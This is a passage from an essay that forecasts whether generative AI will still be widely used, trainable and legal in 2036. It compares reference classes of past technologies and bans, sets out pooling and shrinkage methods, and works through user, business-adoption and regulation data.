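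The post gives plausible reasons why bans tend to stick. Passing a regulation is easier than repealing one. The coalition that won a ban usually still exists when the ban comes up for renewal, and the banned industry has less money to fight it. Investors and students move to other fields, so the technology may recover slowly even after a full repeal.

But the search was too informal to show that full reversals are rare, and other examples are easy to find. New York City banned pinball machines in 1942 and legalized them in 1976. China banned the sale of video game consoles in 2000 and lifted the last of the ban in 2015. By then Chinese players had turned to computers and phones, and consoles never became as popular there as in Japan or the United States. This supports the post's view that use can stay low after a ban ends, although in China the reason was that players had substitutes, not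 that investors were scarce.

A 2023 study by Zach Freitas-Groff, which AI Impacts cites in a footnote, provides better evidence on how long restrictions last. It followed many kinds of policies that American states had decided by close referendums. The share still in force fell to about 40 percent over a few decades and then stayed there, even after a century.

A constant s cannot produce this pattern. If 40 percent of policies survive for 30 years, s is about 3 percent a year, and only 5 percent should survive for a hundred. Some policies are evidently much more durable than others, and the fragile ones disappear first, as Ord argued about technologies. An old ban is therefore more likely to continue than a new one. If some restrictions never end, the formula r/(r + s) also understates the long-run share with a restriction, but the difference over ten years is small.

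### AI's own short record

Italy was also the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for using the data to train the system and no check on users' ages. OpenAI shut off access in Italy, then added an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a form people could use to object to the use of their data. The service returned on 28 April.

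The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries during the block. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. So the block was only partly effective, even during those four weeks.

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023, less than two months after its release, over fears about cheating and inaccurate answers. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the ban and conceded that it had been hasty. In September 2026 the city restricted AI again. "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?" (Education Week, September 2026) reported that New York had banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools and that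 Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all its students. They are the two largest school districts in the country.

New York has imposed a restriction, lifted it, and imposed a partial one in less than four years, whereas Italy took almost four decades to lift one restriction on nuclear power. The difference is partly physical, since officials can unblock a website in an afternoon, and the product will have improved while it was blocked because people elsewhere kept using it. The Italian regulator also set conditions that OpenAI could meet in weeks, but the nuclear restriction was a response to Chernobyl, which no power company could undo.

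The new school limits may last longer than the one New York imposed in January 2023 in response to a product that hardly any teacher had used. New York and Los Angeles set the 2026 limits after more than three years of experience with the product, so they are less likely to discover within a few months that they misunderstood it.

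## How to average across reference classes

Different reference classes support very different forecasts for generative AI. The telecommunications services of 1955 suggest that it will last, while the office machines of 1955 and The Economist's count of hyped technologies suggest that this is much less likely. A forecaster who wants a single probability for 2036 has to pick one of these classes or combine several.

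Daniel Kahneman advises consulting several reference classes and doing "some more thinking" if they disagree. If they tend to agree, he said in an interview on Conversable Economist, the forecast is probably about right. His advice doesn't include a method for combining them. Statisticians have several formulas for combining probabilities, and each is based on a different assumption about why the probabilities differ.

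### The linear pool

The simplest formula is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average. If the classes have base rates p₁ and p₂, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one, the forecast is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂.

An equally weighted linear pool averages The Economist's 40 percent and the hypothetical 95 percent for technologies that most businesses had already adopted. The result is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 67.5 percent.

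Taking a weighted average is exactly right when the law of total probability applies. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, and 40 percent of patients recover from one and 95 percent from the other. If the doctor thinks the diseases equally likely, the patient's chance of recovery is 67.5 percent. The calculation works because the patient has exactly one of the diseases and each weight is the probability of having that disease.

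Generative AI belongs to both classes, so the forecaster has to reword the choice as one between options that can't both be true. The weight on 40 percent can be the chance that the record of hyped technologies is the better guide to AI. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool on these grounds, arguing that someone who has several models and thinks one is roughly correct, but doesn't know which, should average their probabilities.

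Treating the weights as probabilities also lets the forecaster update them on evidence. Suppose the forecaster learns that generative AI has a feature five times as common among technologies of the 95 percent kind as among the other kind. The weights go from 1:1 to 5:1, and the forecast rises from 67.5 to about 86 percent.

### The geometric mean of odds

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 40 percent is odds of 0.67 and 95 percent is odds of 19. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which here is √(0.67 × 19), or about 3.56. Converting back to a probability gives 3.56/4.56, or about 78 percent.

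Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging their logarithms. Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), explains that log odds are a natural scale because, under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence adds the same amount to them whatever the starting probability. If several people start with the same view and each sees some evidence, averaging their log odds gives the view they would hold after seeing evidence of average strength. The method therefore suits rival opinions from people who have each already weighed what they know.

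Logarithmic pooling also gives confident opinions more influence. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and splits almost all the probability between the other two. Another does the same after looking under the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but a linear pool gives that bed a probability of only about 50 percent, while a logarithmic pool gives it about 95 percent.

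The blog post's main objection to averaging log odds is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100 percent. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, and three experts each give a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. By symmetry each event should get a third, but averaging the log odds gives each 32.5 percent, a total of 97.5. One commenter suggested rescaling the results to add up to 100. The author replied that the probability of one event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

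The post also warns that one unreliable source can shift an average of log odds by any amount. For example, "general-purpose technologies" all lasted by definition, so that class has a base rate of 100 percent. This means infinite odds, so the geometric mean of odds would give 100 percent whatever the other classes' base rates were. An equally weighted linear pool of 100 and 40 percent would give 70 percent, which is still too high but takes the other class into account.

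The linear pool is the better default when the doubt is about which group of past technologies AI resembles. Tests on real forecasts tend to favor log odds. Neyman reports that logarithmic pooling usually beats linear pooling, and another commenter on the post reports the same for yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. But those tests combined the opinions of people who had thought about each question, whereas a base rate is a count that nobody has adjusted for the case at hand.

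The choice of weights matters more than the choice between the two formulas.

| Weight on the 95 percent class | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 54% | 61% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 78% |
| 75% | 81% | 89% |

### Shrinkage

Neither average accounts for the number of cases behind each rate. Shrinkage does, by moving the close class's rate further toward the loose class's when the close class has fewer cases. The invented classes from earlier, in which 3 of 4 close cases and 90 of 200 loose ones lasted, illustrate this.

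If x of n close cases lasted and the loose class has rate m, the estimate is

(x + km)/(n + k).

The prior strength, k, is the number of cases' worth of evidence that the loose class's rate counts for. With k = 6, the estimate is (3 + 6 × 0.45)/(4 + 6), or 57 percent. This is equivalent to adding six imaginary technologies, 45 percent of which lasted, to the four real ones. If 30 of 40 close cases had lasted, the same formula would give 71 percent, because the six imaginary cases would matter much less.

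The strength reflects how much someone thinks kinds of technology differ. In the usual version of the model, a strength of 6 around 45 percent means that the true survival rates of different kinds typically lie about 19 percentage points from 45 percent. Someone who thinks the kinds differ a great deal might choose a strength of 1 and get an estimate of 69 percent, while someone who thinks they barely differ might choose 20 and get 50 percent.

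A hierarchical model estimates the strength from data. Suppose the forecaster sorts the 200 loose cases into ten kinds of 20 technologies each, such as kitchen appliances, vehicles and office machines, and calculates a survival rate for each kind. Even if every kind had the same true rate, chance alone would scatter the ten results with a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the observed standard deviation is 21 points, the kinds do differ, and the excess implies a strength of about 6. The model then pulls every kind's rate toward the common rate, moving small groups more than large ones. It can have more levels, pulling the rate for chatbots toward the rate for digital services, and that rate toward the one for technologies in general.

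This method assumes that, before looking at the results, the forecaster has no reason to expect the close class to do better or worse than other kinds of technology. If every technology in AI's close class already had hundreds of millions of users, 45 percent would be the wrong rate to shrink toward.

### An exercise with superhuman AI

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose study of referendums measured how long policies last, combined dozens of base rates in 2023 to estimate the impact of superhuman AI. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, asked how likely such AI is to cause human extinction and what share of humanity's resources it would control. He used six broad classes:

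- known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids
- species much more intelligent than those before them
- governments and corporations, compared with individuals
- existing AI systems
- product defects
- earlier inventions

He started with equal weights, reduced the weights of estimates that largely repeated one another, and made some further changes by intuition. He gave the most weight to the class of intelligent species, followed by known extinction threats. He then reported both a weighted arithmetic mean and a weighted geometric mean of odds. Since a zero would force the geometric mean to zero, he replaced zeros and ones with the next most extreme value in the set.

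For extinction within fifty years, the arithmetic mean was 3.75 percent and the geometric mean was 0.032 percent, more than a hundred times smaller. When all the rates are well inside the range from 0 to 100 percent, as 40 and 95 are, the choice of formula changes the answer by several points. When some rates are tiny, the choice can determine whether a risk looks serious or negligible. One of the product-defect figures was about two in ten billion, which hardly affects an arithmetic mean but pulls a geometric mean down sharply.

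Replacing zeros this way is also somewhat arbitrary, because the substitute depends on which other estimates are in the set. Shrinkage handles zeros better. Freitas-Groff applied a small amount of it to earlier inventions by adding one imaginary case that counted as half a disaster. If none of nine threatening inventions had caused extinction, the estimate would be 0.5/10, or 5 percent. That estimate is above zero only because of the imaginary case, and he concedes that his estimates here depend heavily on this assumption, since nobody has ever observed human extinction.

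Different ways of combining the classes give a risk of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and at least one summary figure looks wrong. His forecasts of AI's share of the economy after fifty years run from 34.3 to 69.3 percent, but he gives their weighted average as 30.5 percent, which is impossible if the weights add up to one. The exercise is more useful for showing that forecasters who arrive at a high extinction risk are mostly relying on what humans did to other animals.

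### Counting the same cases twice

Nine of the figures in Freitas-Groff's class of intelligent species come from a single event, the extinction of large animals after humans arrived. He measured it as a share of large species (50 percent), of large and medium-sized mammals (34 percent), and of large genera (67 percent). He then divided each figure by the number of great apes and, separately, by the number of primates, since the other apes and monkeys had caused no extinctions that he knew of. Cutting the weights of such estimates, as he did, is right because nine equally weighted figures would have counted one event as nine.

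The same thing can easily happen with technologies. Suppose a forecaster averages five classes: hyped technologies, investment bubbles, products that the press called the next big thing, failed gadgets revived under new names, and technologies that most businesses had adopted. If the first four each have a base rate of 40 percent and the last has a base rate of 95 percent, the equal-weight average is 51 percent. But the first four would share many members, and treating them as one class raises the average to 67.5 percent. Giving every class the same weight is not neutral, because anyone can increase the influence of a favorite class by splitting it up.

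Double counting also makes agreement between reference classes less reassuring than Kahneman suggests. The Economist's list and the first *MIT Technology Review* list both give 40 percent, but even if the two figures measured the same thing, they would not be fully separate evidence, because biometrics was on both lists.

A less obvious kind of double counting occurs when each rate has already been shrunk toward the same general rate. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) points out that if two experts start from the same prior information, averaging their forecasts counts that information twice, when it should be counted once.

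Suppose the forecaster finds another close class, in which 7 of 10 technologies lasted. Shrinking its rate with a strength of 6 gives 61 percent, and averaging that with the first class's 57 percent gives 59 percent. But if the classes have no members in common, the forecaster has 14 close cases, of which 10 lasted. Adding the six imaginary cases once gives (10 + 2.7)/20, or 63.5 percent, which is higher than either class's estimate.

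If both classes include the same three technologies, all of which lasted, there are only 11 distinct close cases, 7 of which lasted, and the correct estimate falls to 57 percent. The average of 59 percent is therefore too low when the classes are separate and too high when they overlap. If the classes list their members by name, the forecaster can avoid the problem by merging the lists and counting each technology once.

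### Rates that should not be averaged

Classes often measure different outcomes. The 40 percent measures recovery from the trough and the 95 percent measures lasting twenty years, so neither is the chance that 500 million people will use generative AI every week in 2036. Freitas-Groff had the same problem when he counted the chance that an invention transforms society as another estimate of the share of resources AI would control. He admitted that a probability and a share are quite different.

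A difference in time span is easier to fix. The forecaster should convert the figures to the same span before averaging. At a steady yearly rate of loss, a 95 percent chance of lasting twenty years is a 97.5 percent chance of lasting ten. Suppose one class loses 1 percent of its members a year and another loses 10 percent. Averaging the yearly losses gives 5.5 percent, which implies that 57 percent of members will last ten years. Averaging the ten-year survival rates, 90 and 35 percent, gives 63 percent, which is correct if one of the two classes is the right guide.

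Forecasters can also choose weights to support a conclusion they have already reached. With rates of 40 and 95 percent, a linear pool can produce any number in between, so a forecaster who wants 80 percent only needs to put 73 percent of the weight on the higher rate. This is a less visible form of reference class tennis, because the published forecast appears to take both classes into account. Forecasters can make this harder to do by writing down the weights and their reasons before looking up the rates, and by publishing the answer under several sets of weights.

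Even with honest weights, an average of two opposed rates may not describe any technology. In the example, some technologies have a 40 percent chance and others have a 95 percent chance, but none has a 67.5 percent chance. Someone who cannot tell which kind generative AI is can still sensibly bet on the average. But it is a poor summary for a school or company planning around AI, because it hides how far one more piece of information could move the forecast in either direction. "Some more thinking" would mean looking for that information, such as how hyped technologies fared when they already had many users.

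Averaging also assumes the true probability lies between the rates for the two classes. Alfred's two classes at the rodeo, scouts and Canadians, give an average of 78 percent, but he had certainly paid. A technology that is both heavily hyped and widely adopted could likewise do better or worse than the typical member of either class.

### Equal or unequal weights

Researchers have studied how to average forecasts for more than fifty years, mostly with economic and business data. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and finds that an equally weighted average is very hard to beat. In a competition to forecast 100,000 time series, one such average came third for the yearly series. Economists call the success of equal weights the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on each method's past accuracy should in theory do better.

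The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights from limited data and get them wrong. For two forecasts, *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the resulting loss as the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. For two base rates, the error in the pool is the error in the weight times the gap between the rates. With rates of 95 and 40 percent, a weight that is off by 10 percentage points makes the pool wrong by 5.5 points. With rates of 60 and 65 percent, the same mistake makes it wrong by half a point.

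Small departures from equal weights rarely matter. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) reports that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different before the difference in their accuracy is meaningful. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a study that found only a very modest case for using unequal weights.

Unequal weights can work when there is a long record to learn from. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined pairs of AI models that had forecast at least 1,000 of the same events, learning the weights on about half the questions and testing them on the rest. The weighted average was at least as accurate as both models in 96 percent of the 1,121 pairs, compared with 66 percent for a plain average.

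Nobody has used reference classes such as "hyped technologies" and "widely adopted technologies" to forecast a thousand outcomes and kept score, so forecasters have no track record for weighting one class over another. The research therefore supports merging classes that overlap, starting with equal weights, and changing those weights only for a reason strong enough to change them a lot.

### Extremizing

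Averages of people's probabilities tend to be too cautious, and a common remedy is to extremize them, which means pushing the average further from the probability people would give before seeing any evidence. Neyman uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value to explain when this makes sense. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is also two thirds. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the right answer is three quarters.

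The probability an expert starts from matters as much as the evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts with separate evidence who both say an event is 25 percent likely. If they started at 50 percent, both found evidence against the event, and their combined evidence justifies 10 percent. If they started at 10 percent, both found evidence for it, and their combined evidence justifies 50 percent.

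A popular method multiplies the average log odds by the square root of three, about 1.73. This raises the 78 percent for generative AI to 90 percent. But the method assumes a starting point of 50 percent, and Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that a forecaster should move the forecast away from the base rate instead. If technologies in mass use normally had a 90 percent chance of lasting, 78 percent would be below the base rate, and the same multiplier would lower it to 64 percent.

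Tests of the recipe on AI forecasters have given mixed results. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the recipe improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1085. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a version of it slightly worsened the score, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) criticizes such corrections as ad hoc because they adjust an average without explaining why it was wrong.

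Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information reduces the case for extremizing and can reverse it, so that the best forecast is less extreme than the average. Reference classes for AI share a lot of information because many of them include the same famous technologies. Two such classes are more like two experts who saw the same coin flip than two who saw different ones, so a forecaster should not extremize their average.

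## A worked forecast for generative AI

A forecast for the three questions for 2036 needs rates that fit each question, and it has to take account of how generative AI is doing at the age of four. The rates in the examples so far don't fit any of the questions. The 40 percent is the share of hyped technologies that climbed out of Gartner's trough, and the 95 percent was invented. Some of the forecast's inputs are counts of past cases, and the others are judgments that another forecaster could reasonably make differently.

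### Users and subscribers

OpenAI aimed for ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026). It got there about seven months late, as AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported at the end of July. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported 1.2 billion on 29 September in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), and the rounded figure was unchanged in early December. The number of users has grown by about half since October 2025, after quadrupling in the previous 14 months. Growth has slowed a great deal, but there is no sign of a fall.

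Hardly any product has had as many users as ChatGPT so soon after launch. AFP says Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. The longer figure is right, since Facebook opened in February 2004 and passed a billion in the autumn of 2012. Facebook was also counting monthly users, which is an easier test than counting weekly users.

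Large counts can mislead, though. In 2013 Google announced that 540 million people a month were using its social network, Google+, but the figure included people who had only used a Google+ feature inside another Google product. Google closed the network to the public in 2019. ChatGPT's count has a different weakness. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI acknowledges that several accounts, devices or cookies can cause one person to be counted more than once. The question for 2036 counts each person once. The true number would already be under 500 million only if the average person appeared 2.4 times in ChatGPT's count, which also leaves out everyone who uses only other companies' chatbots.

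None of these totals shows how many people who try a chatbot keep using it, because newcomers can replace those who quit. Payment is better evidence of continued use. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that about one weekly user in twelve now pays. He adds that OpenAI announced 50 million subscribers in February, but warns that this figure left out business plans. The Chinese outlet DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, reports more than 9 million paying business users at that time. Including them, the number of paying users rose from about 59 million to 100 million in nine months, an increase of about 70 percent. Weekly users rose by about a third over the same period, so a growing share of users think the product is worth paying for.

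### Business use

Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7 percent at the start to about 10 percent in late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share saying yes to the broader question rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

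The bureau then changed the wording again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that an executive order had led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses that are unsure has risen to 13.9 percent, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. If all of these businesses were users, the share using AI would be about 39 percent.

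This survey has produced two false alarms. The Economist read a small dip in 2024 as a bad sign for AI. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show use falling from around 14 percent to 12 percent at companies with 250 or more employees. Willison redrew the chart a year later using the broader question, and it showed use at large companies rising from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 41 percent in October.

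Businesses have also adopted AI at roughly the rate they expected. A Federal Reserve (2026) note found that about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and about that many were by the end of June. The following winter, firms expected use to reach 22 percent within six months, according to Census researchers in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Surveyed use was 21.8 percent in late July. If firms had planned to use AI and then dropped it after a trial, use would have fallen short of these expectations.

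Other surveys give much higher figures for business use. Benaich (2026), who invests in AI companies, compares several of them in *AI adoption in 2026*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, explains that the figures differ partly because the Census Bureau counts a ten-person landscaping company and a bank with 40,000 staff as one firm each, whereas the Atlanta Fed weights firms by headcount.

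| Who counts as a user | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the last two weeks, autumn 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| US firms, weighted by employment, winter 2025–26 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job, late 2025 | 41% | Brown |
| US customers of the payments company Ramp that paid for AI, September 2026 | 56% | Benaich |
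| Firms in four countries, according to executives | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US firms in the Atlanta Fed's survey, late 2025 | 78% | Brown |
| Organizations in McKinsey's worldwide survey, 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

AI therefore belongs to the class of "technologies that most businesses had adopted" on four of these measures but not on the other three. A class based on use by individuals is safer and better fits the question about 500 million people.

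Business use is also shallow. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The Census researchers found that 57 percent of adopting firms used it in three or fewer functions. In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents credited AI with some improvement in earnings. A firm that uses a tool for an hour or two a week could give it up without much trouble.

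### Debt, open weights and opinion

The largest cloud companies are borrowing heavily to build data centers. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimates of more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds this year, about 8 percent of everything creditworthy companies issue, and more than $4 trillion in total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments. The Bank expects the industry to need still more money in 2027. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and notes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn.

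Subscriptions are small beside these sums. If ChatGPT's 100 million subscribers paid an average of $15 a month, which is a guess, they would bring in $18 billion a year. One year's subscriptions need not match one year's bonds, because other companies have revenue too and a data center earns money for years, but the lenders are counting on revenue that does not exist yet.

A crash could not remove the models that companies have already published. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can keep running it after its maker closes. The Bank says such open-weight models could cost less to run than proprietary ones, but it raises this as a danger because people can strip out the models' safeguards.

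American public opinion is wary of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published on 8 October, reports a poll in which about eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the split on pace: 64 percent said too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent too slow. These answers are about speed, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast can still use a chatbot every day.

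### Will 500 million people use it every week?

The forecaster starts out knowing that generative AI has had enormous attention but has not looked up how many people use it. Generative AI could turn out like the typical hyped technology or like a technology in everyday use.

For hyped technologies, the forecaster can use The Economist's 40 percent, which is a rough count. That figure is too high in that a technology can leave the trough without coming near half a billion users, and too low in that Gartner has already moved generative AI applications out of the trough.

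For technologies in everyday use, the cases are the ten from 1955: six communications services and four office tools. The communications services had a 91 percent chance of lasting any ten years when replacement counts as a loss. Here a successor that does the same job counts as survival, so all ten lasted, for a total of 710 technology-years without a loss. A loss rate of zero would mean that a technology in everyday use can never fade, so the calculation adds half an imaginary loss, as Zach Freitas-Groff did for dangerous inventions. That gives a yearly loss rate of 0.5/710, or 0.07 percent, and a 99.3 percent chance of lasting ten years. The forecast uses 95 percent, a judgment about midway between 91 and 99, because people could still be doing the job with AI in 2036 while fewer than 500 million of them did it every week.

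The forecaster starts by giving the two records equal weight, which is also a judgment, and the linear pool gives 67.5 percent. The weights should then change according to how much more often lasting technologies are used this widely at this age than fading ones. Suppose 30 percent of technologies that last would have had use on this scale after four years, compared with 3 percent of those that fade. The adoption evidence is then ten times as likely if generative AI will last. Nobody has counted how many technologies of each kind reached this scale, so the factor of ten is a judgment, and the most important one in the calculation.

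Even weights are odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 1, which is a weight of 10/11, or 91 percent, on the everyday record and 9 percent on the hyped one. The forecast becomes

0.09 × 40% + 0.91 × 95% = 90%.

Shallow business use of generative AI is evidence against it lasting. If such use were twice as likely for a fading technology as for a lasting one, the odds would drop to 5 to 1 and the forecast to 86 percent. But firms also took decades to get much out of electric motors and computers, so a factor of two may be too large, and the forecast stays at 90 percent.

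Debt hardly changes the weights, because investors also put too much money into railways and internet companies, and those technologies lasted. The poll hardly changes them either. If anything, it supports the case for lasting, since people seldom complain that a fading technology is developing too fast. Gott's rule, which gave ChatGPT a 29 percent chance of lasting another ten years, gets no weight because it ignores everything except age.

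### Using adoption twice

It is easy to count the same evidence twice in this calculation. Someone might put generative AI in the class of widely adopted technologies because a billion people use it, and then raise the weight on that class for the same reason. A forecaster can either choose the class by adoption or update on adoption. The calculation above only updates on adoption, since it starts from the attention generative AI has received and brings in the user numbers afterward.

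A less obvious version of this mistake is to treat weekly users, paying subscribers and the Census survey as three separate pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely for a lasting technology as for one that doesn't last. The odds would be 1,000 to 1 and the forecast 95 percent. But all three mostly measure the same thing, because a technology with a billion users was always likely to have many subscribers and business customers. Raising the forecast from 90 to 95 percent halves the stated chance of failure.

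### Abandoned AI systems

A forecaster might also adjust the forecast for how often organizations give up AI systems. *To Build or Not to Build?* has the fullest recent data. It found 143 entries, out of 2,109 in an AI incident database, that suggested someone had stopped or withdrawn a system. It then excluded 52 that did not involve AI, or in which the organization had kept or revived the system, leaving 91 cases from 2016 to 2025.

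Organizations dropped 77 of the 91 systems, or 85 percent, after putting them into use. Ethical concerns, most often bias or privacy, were a factor in 81 cases. Legal concerns were a factor in 38, usually under data protection law or rules for specific fields such as housing or hiring.

The 85 percent reflects the source of the cases, an incident database that collects systems that caused public trouble. Few systems do that before anyone uses them. The researchers also surveyed people who build AI, who described 12 abandoned projects. At least nine ended before deployment, mostly because of technical difficulties, money or management, and only a few because of ethics.

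We could learn little about generative AI as a whole even from a complete list of dropped systems, because nobody has counted the systems that organizations kept, and many of the dropped systems were not generative AI. The researchers also found that giving up a system is often temporary or local. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh, and the hiring company HireVue removed only the facial analysis from its screening software. Some of the surveyed builders stopped because buying a system was cheaper or easier than making one, so projects counted as abandoned may have added customers to larger AI companies.

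So the likelihood ratio for this evidence is close to one, and the weights don't change. The legal cases are more useful for the question about bans, because they show that the law usually stops AI one system at a time, under rules that mostly existed already.

### Will anyone still be able to train the models?

The one suitable reference class for this question is know-how that many makers hold. People can still make all ten technologies of 1955, including typewriters and carbon paper. The same calculation, which adds half an imaginary loss to the observed count of zero, therefore gives a 0.7 percent chance of losing the know-how within ten years.

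The answer could also be "no" if governments halted training everywhere, even of models no better than GPT-4 was in 2023, and enforced the halt through all of 2036. Or a war or other disaster could stop training. The forecast includes a 1 percent chance of a government halt and a 0.5 percent chance of such a disaster. Both numbers are judgments that no class of past cases could do much to check. Subtracting them and the 0.7 percent from 100 leaves a forecast of about 98 percent.

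Published weights matter only indirectly for this question, because running an old model does not count. Anyone can study a published model's design, which makes the know-how harder to lose.

### Will a G20 country ban chatbots?

Six European countries restricted nuclear power in about 1,500 country-years, a rate of 0.4 percent a year. A ban on chatbots has to begin by the end of 2035 to last a full year before the deadline. That leaves nine years for each of the G20's 19 member countries, or 171 country-years. If the countries decided independently, the chance of at least one ban at that rate would be 1 − 0.996¹⁷¹, or about 50 percent.

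But most of those restrictions stopped companies from building or running plants, and people went on using nuclear electricity. A closer class is general bans on a kind of digital consumer product. Eleven such kinds are email, web search, online shopping, online games, game consoles, messaging, internet calls, social networks, video sharing, smartphones and cryptocurrency trading. Following each in the 19 countries since 2000, or since it appeared if later, gives about 4,800 country-years. Three general bans come to mind: China's on consoles, Saudi Arabia's on internet calls, which it lifted in 2017, and China's on cryptocurrency trading, from 2021. That is a rate of 0.06 percent a year, which gives a 10 percent chance of a chatbot ban. Both lists are from memory, and the estimate would rise with any missing ban and fall with any missing product.

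None of the 19 G20 countries has imposed such a ban in the four years since ChatGPT came out. That record is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, so it barely helps to choose between the classes, and the weights are almost entirely a matter of judgment. A weight of 90 percent on digital products and 10 percent on nuclear power gives a forecast of 14 percent.

The countries would not decide independently, either. If the 19 behaved like ten independent countries, the same calculation would give 8 percent. The forecast is 10 percent, between the two results.

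### Which choices matter

The table changes one input at a time. The ban rows start from the 14 percent figure, before any adjustment for countries acting together. Some rows change inputs that are judgments, which no existing count would settle.

| Question | What changes | Count or judgment | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Nothing | | 90% | 93% |
| Use | Even weights, no updating | Judgment | 68% | 78% |
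| Use | Adoption evidence 3 times likelier, not 10 | Judgment | 81% | 89% |
| Use | Adoption evidence 30 times likelier | Judgment | 93% | 94% |
| Use | Hyped class at 20%, not 40% | Count | 88% | 93% |
| Use | Everyday class at 80%, not 95% | Count | 76% | 77% |
| Use | Everyday class at 99% | Count | 94% | 98% |
| Ban | Nothing | | 14% | 12% |
| Ban | Digital products only | Count | 10% | 10% |
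| Ban | Nuclear power only | Count | 50% | 50% |
| Ban | Even weights | Judgment | 30% | 25% |
| Ban | 19 countries act like ten | Judgment | 8% | 7% |
| Training | Nothing | | 98% | 98% |
| Training | 5% chance of a worldwide halt, not 1% | Judgment | 94% | 94% |
| Training | 5% weight on secret, single-maker technologies, half of which lapse | Judgment | 95% | 98% |

The forecast of use depends most on the weights until the adoption evidence is included. After that, it depends most on the rate for everyday technologies, which carries 91 percent of the weight. Changing that rate by ten points moves the forecast by nine, while the same change in the hyped rate moves it by one. Whether The Economist counted correctly therefore matters less to the forecast than the rate for everyday technologies.

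The 80 percent in the table comes from five digital products that spread very fast: instant messaging, text messaging, file sharing, Google+ and the Covid contact-tracing apps. Four of the five lasted, if successors count. These products are a closer match to chatbots than the telegram is, but they were picked because they are memorable, and with only five cases, one different outcome would change the rate by 20 points.

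The forecast for bans depends on the choice of reference class, since one class gives five times the probability of the other. The forecast for training depends on how likely a worldwide halt is. The choice of pooling rule changes the forecast for use by ten percentage points when the classes are weighted equally, but by only three once the evidence is included.

### The skeptic

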